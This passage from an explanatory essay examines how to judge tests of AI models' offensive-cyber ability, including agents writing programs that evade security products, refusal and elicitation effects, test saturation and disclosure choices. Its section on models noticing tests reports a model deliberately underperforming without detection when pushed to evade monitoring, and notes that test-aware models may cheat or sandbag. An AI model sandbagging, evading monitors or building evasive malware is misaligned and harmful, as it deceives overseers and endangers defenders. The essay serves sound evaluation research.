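DeepSeek's and GPT-6 Luna's intervals overlap widely, so DeepSeek's three-run lead is weak evidence that it is better. Because both models faced the same 18 combinations of product and payload, testers can also compare their results on each combination. DeepSeek passed three that GPT-6 Luna failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally good, three differences would all favour the same model one time in four. DeepSeek and Qwen differed on seven combinations, and DeepSeek passed all seven. If those two were equally good,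 seven differences would all favour the same model only one time in 64.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, but BypassGym's runs share models, products and payloads. Thirteen of the 19 failures came from three of the 18 combinations of product and payload. When one model fails on a hard combination, the others are likely to fail too, so their failures add little information.

A standard correction estimates how many independent runs the sample is worth:

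Effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (no more alike than any other runs) to 1 (always the same). The 90 runs form 18 combinations of five runs each, and the individual results that Yuan and colleagues published give a ρ of about 0.48. The 90 runs therefore provide about as much information as 31 independent runs, and the interval widens to 62–90 per cent. This estimate is rough because it ignores that each model also appears 18 times.

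The shared difficulty matters much less for a claim about only these 18 combinations, because the testers ran all of them. A claim about security products in general rests on a sample of six products, with pass rates from 33 to 100 per cent, so even the wider interval is probably too narrow.

Repeated runs would show how much of each result is luck. GPT-6 Luna refused after 25 seconds in its run with one payload on Bitdefender, but one run can't show whether it would refuse every time. Ten runs per combination would answer that, but would not show how the model would do against a seventh product.

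Lukošiūtė and Swanda ran their 100 questions five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 55 per cent, with a standard error of one percentage point. That error measures only how much the model's answers varied between runs. If the 100 questions were a random sample of what attackers ask, the Wilson interval would run from 45 to 64 per cent. The researchers instead favoured techniques that software could grade, so the true uncertainty is larger.

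### What a failure or a success leaves open

A failed test shows only that the model failed in that set-up. A model's best performance depends on elicitation, and an attacker may put more effort into that than a tester. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that eight hours of computing on one data-centre chip was enough to improve an agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 per cent, with no outside help. A developer that tested only the original agent would have underestimated what an attacker with modest resources could do with it.

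*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on offensive tasks rises steadily with spending, while the strongest models come close to their best on defensive tasks within about 20 tool calls. A failure at a low budget is therefore weaker evidence of inability in an attack test than in a defence test. If testers publish the success rate at several budgets, readers can see whether it was still rising at the largest one.

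Evaluators can bound the effect of refusals by recalculating the score as if every refused run had passed. Three of BypassGym's failed runs involved refusals. If all three had passed, the score would have been 74 of 90, or 82 per cent, so refusals can't have hidden much ability in that test. If a model refused half the tasks, the same calculation would give a range of 50 percentage points, which is too wide to be much use.

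Evidence that a model can't do a task becomes persuasive when the testers have removed its safeguards, tried more than one scaffold, raised the budget until the score stopped improving, and had a person solve the same task with the same tools. Few published tests meet all these conditions.

A success can overstate a model's ability if much of the work came from somewhere else. Yuan and colleagues call their success rates lower bounds because the library they gave the agents covers only some of the known methods. That is fair for agents with good reference material, but the rates overstate what agents can do alone, since success fell sharply without the library.

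The oracle can also be too generous. A quick way to check this is to think of the least useful program that would pass. In BypassGym, that program would still have to carry out commands and move files, but it could set off every alarm on the machine. Lukošiūtė and Swanda graded many answers by searching for expected words, so an answer that mentioned the right command in a wrong explanation could pass. Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *From Promise to Peril*, add that most tests of security AI use controlled environments that lack the complexity of live networks.

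### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which came from evaluations. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

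The scores depend partly on the method. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, because a fixed set could lower a score by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on the source of the real transcripts, because every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more likely to be real. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from thinking about it during a task.

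Evidence suggests that current models consider whether they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Transformer reports that Apollo considered its own tests less informative as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. This is not evidence that the model does so unprompted.

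Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found little effect when reasoning models say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even if they never mention being tested. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test is useful, but a low count doesn't prove that awareness had no effect.

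A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse more often than it otherwise would. In a test of ability, it may score too low because it underperforms, or too high because it cheats by exploiting what it knows about benchmarks. Testers can run the same tasks in a plainly artificial version and a more realistic one, and report the difference. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also adjust the activity linked to recognising tests and see whether its behaviour changes.

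### Scores that go out of date

A sound result can be out of date within months. In mid-2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. A company that had planned its defences around the earlier finding would have had little time to adjust.

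Tests also saturate when the strongest models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. OpenAI has retired two of its older tests of resistance to malicious instructions for this reason. Harder tests restore the differences. On FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results leave room for the next model to score higher. But testers can't compare scores on a new test with earlier ones unless they run at least one model on both the old and new versions.

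Security products also change, so an old evasion score may no longer hold. For example, nine BypassGym programs stopped working within weeks.

### What to release and what to withhold

Publishing attack tests helps other researchers check the work and helps defenders fix weaknesses, but it can also help attackers. Yuan and colleagues plan to release BypassGym's source code and complete experimental data after peer review, but will withhold the payloads, the ready-to-run programs and the licensed security products. They have disclosed their results to all the vendors.

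The most sensitive item may be the library. Its contents are already public and it isn't on the list of things they plan to withhold, but having it added ten passes in 36 runs, and an attacker would gain the same advantage. Yuan and colleagues point out a similar trade-off in feedback from security products, since a precise reason for a block helps a defender find the problem but also helps an attacker plan the next attempt. They could release the library only to verified researchers and still publish its size and general contents.

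Lukošiūtė and Swanda released all their questions and a website that shows the models' answers. They reasoned that AI companies had already documented the same abilities, so open research would do more good than harm. That argument is strong for questions about common techniques, but it would be much weaker for a working program that gets past a current security product.

Withholding material makes results harder to reproduce. Without the 71 programs, outsiders can't confirm that the programs worked as described. Outsiders would have to generate new ones, with models that may have changed, and test them against products that the vendors may have fixed because of the disclosure. A different result could then come from an error in the original study, a successful fix or ordinary variation.

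Several measures reduce this cost without publishing an attack:

- The testers can publish the result of every run, as Yuan and colleagues did, so that readers can recalculate the rates.
- An independent laboratory can receive the withheld programs under an agreement, rerun some of them and publish its findings.
- The testers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each program, which later proves that nobody has altered it but doesn't reveal its contents.
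- Vendors can receive the programs first, with a fixed date for publication, so that they have time to respond but can't delay the paper indefinitely.

### A checklist applied to an invented report

Suppose a security company announces that "Model Q writes ransomware that beats endpoint protection 90 per cent of the time" and that novices can now attack like professionals. According to the appendix, the testers sent the model 30 requests in March 2026 and gave it a working program to adapt. It refused 10 requests and produced 20 programs, 18 of which were still running after 30 seconds on a machine with one security product. The company published its requests but not the programs, and it did not contact the product's vendor.

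| Question | Invented report | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test match the claim? | The claim covers ransomware, evasion and novices | No novice took part, and nobody checked that any files were encrypted |
| What is the least useful program that would pass? | One that runs for 30 seconds | A program that does nothing would pass |
| Which attempts count? | 18 of 20, leaving out refusals | With refusals included, 18 of 30 is 60%, with an interval of 42% to 75% |
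| Are the runs independent? | One model, one product, one starting program | The true uncertainty is larger, and other products remain untested |
| What did the model contribute? | It adapted a supplied program | The testers needed to run the supplied program unchanged |
| How hard did the testers try? | One attempt per request | The 10 refusals are not evidence of inability |
| Did the model recognise the test? | Nobody checked | The refusal rate may not hold for real users |
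| Is the result current? | March 2026, product version missing | Someone needs to repeat it on the current version |
| Who would use this, at what cost and with what effect? | No analysis | The report supports no claim about risk |
| Can anyone check it? | Requests only, and the vendor doesn't know | An independent laboratory and the vendor need the programs |

The evidence supports a much narrower statement:

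> In March 2026, Model Q received a working program and 30 requests to adapt it. In 18 cases the result ran for at least 30 seconds on a machine with one security product. The model refused 10 requests, and two programs failed.

The easiest improvement would be to run the supplied program unchanged on the same machine. If it also survived for 30 seconds, the test would give no evidence that Model Q had helped it evade anything.
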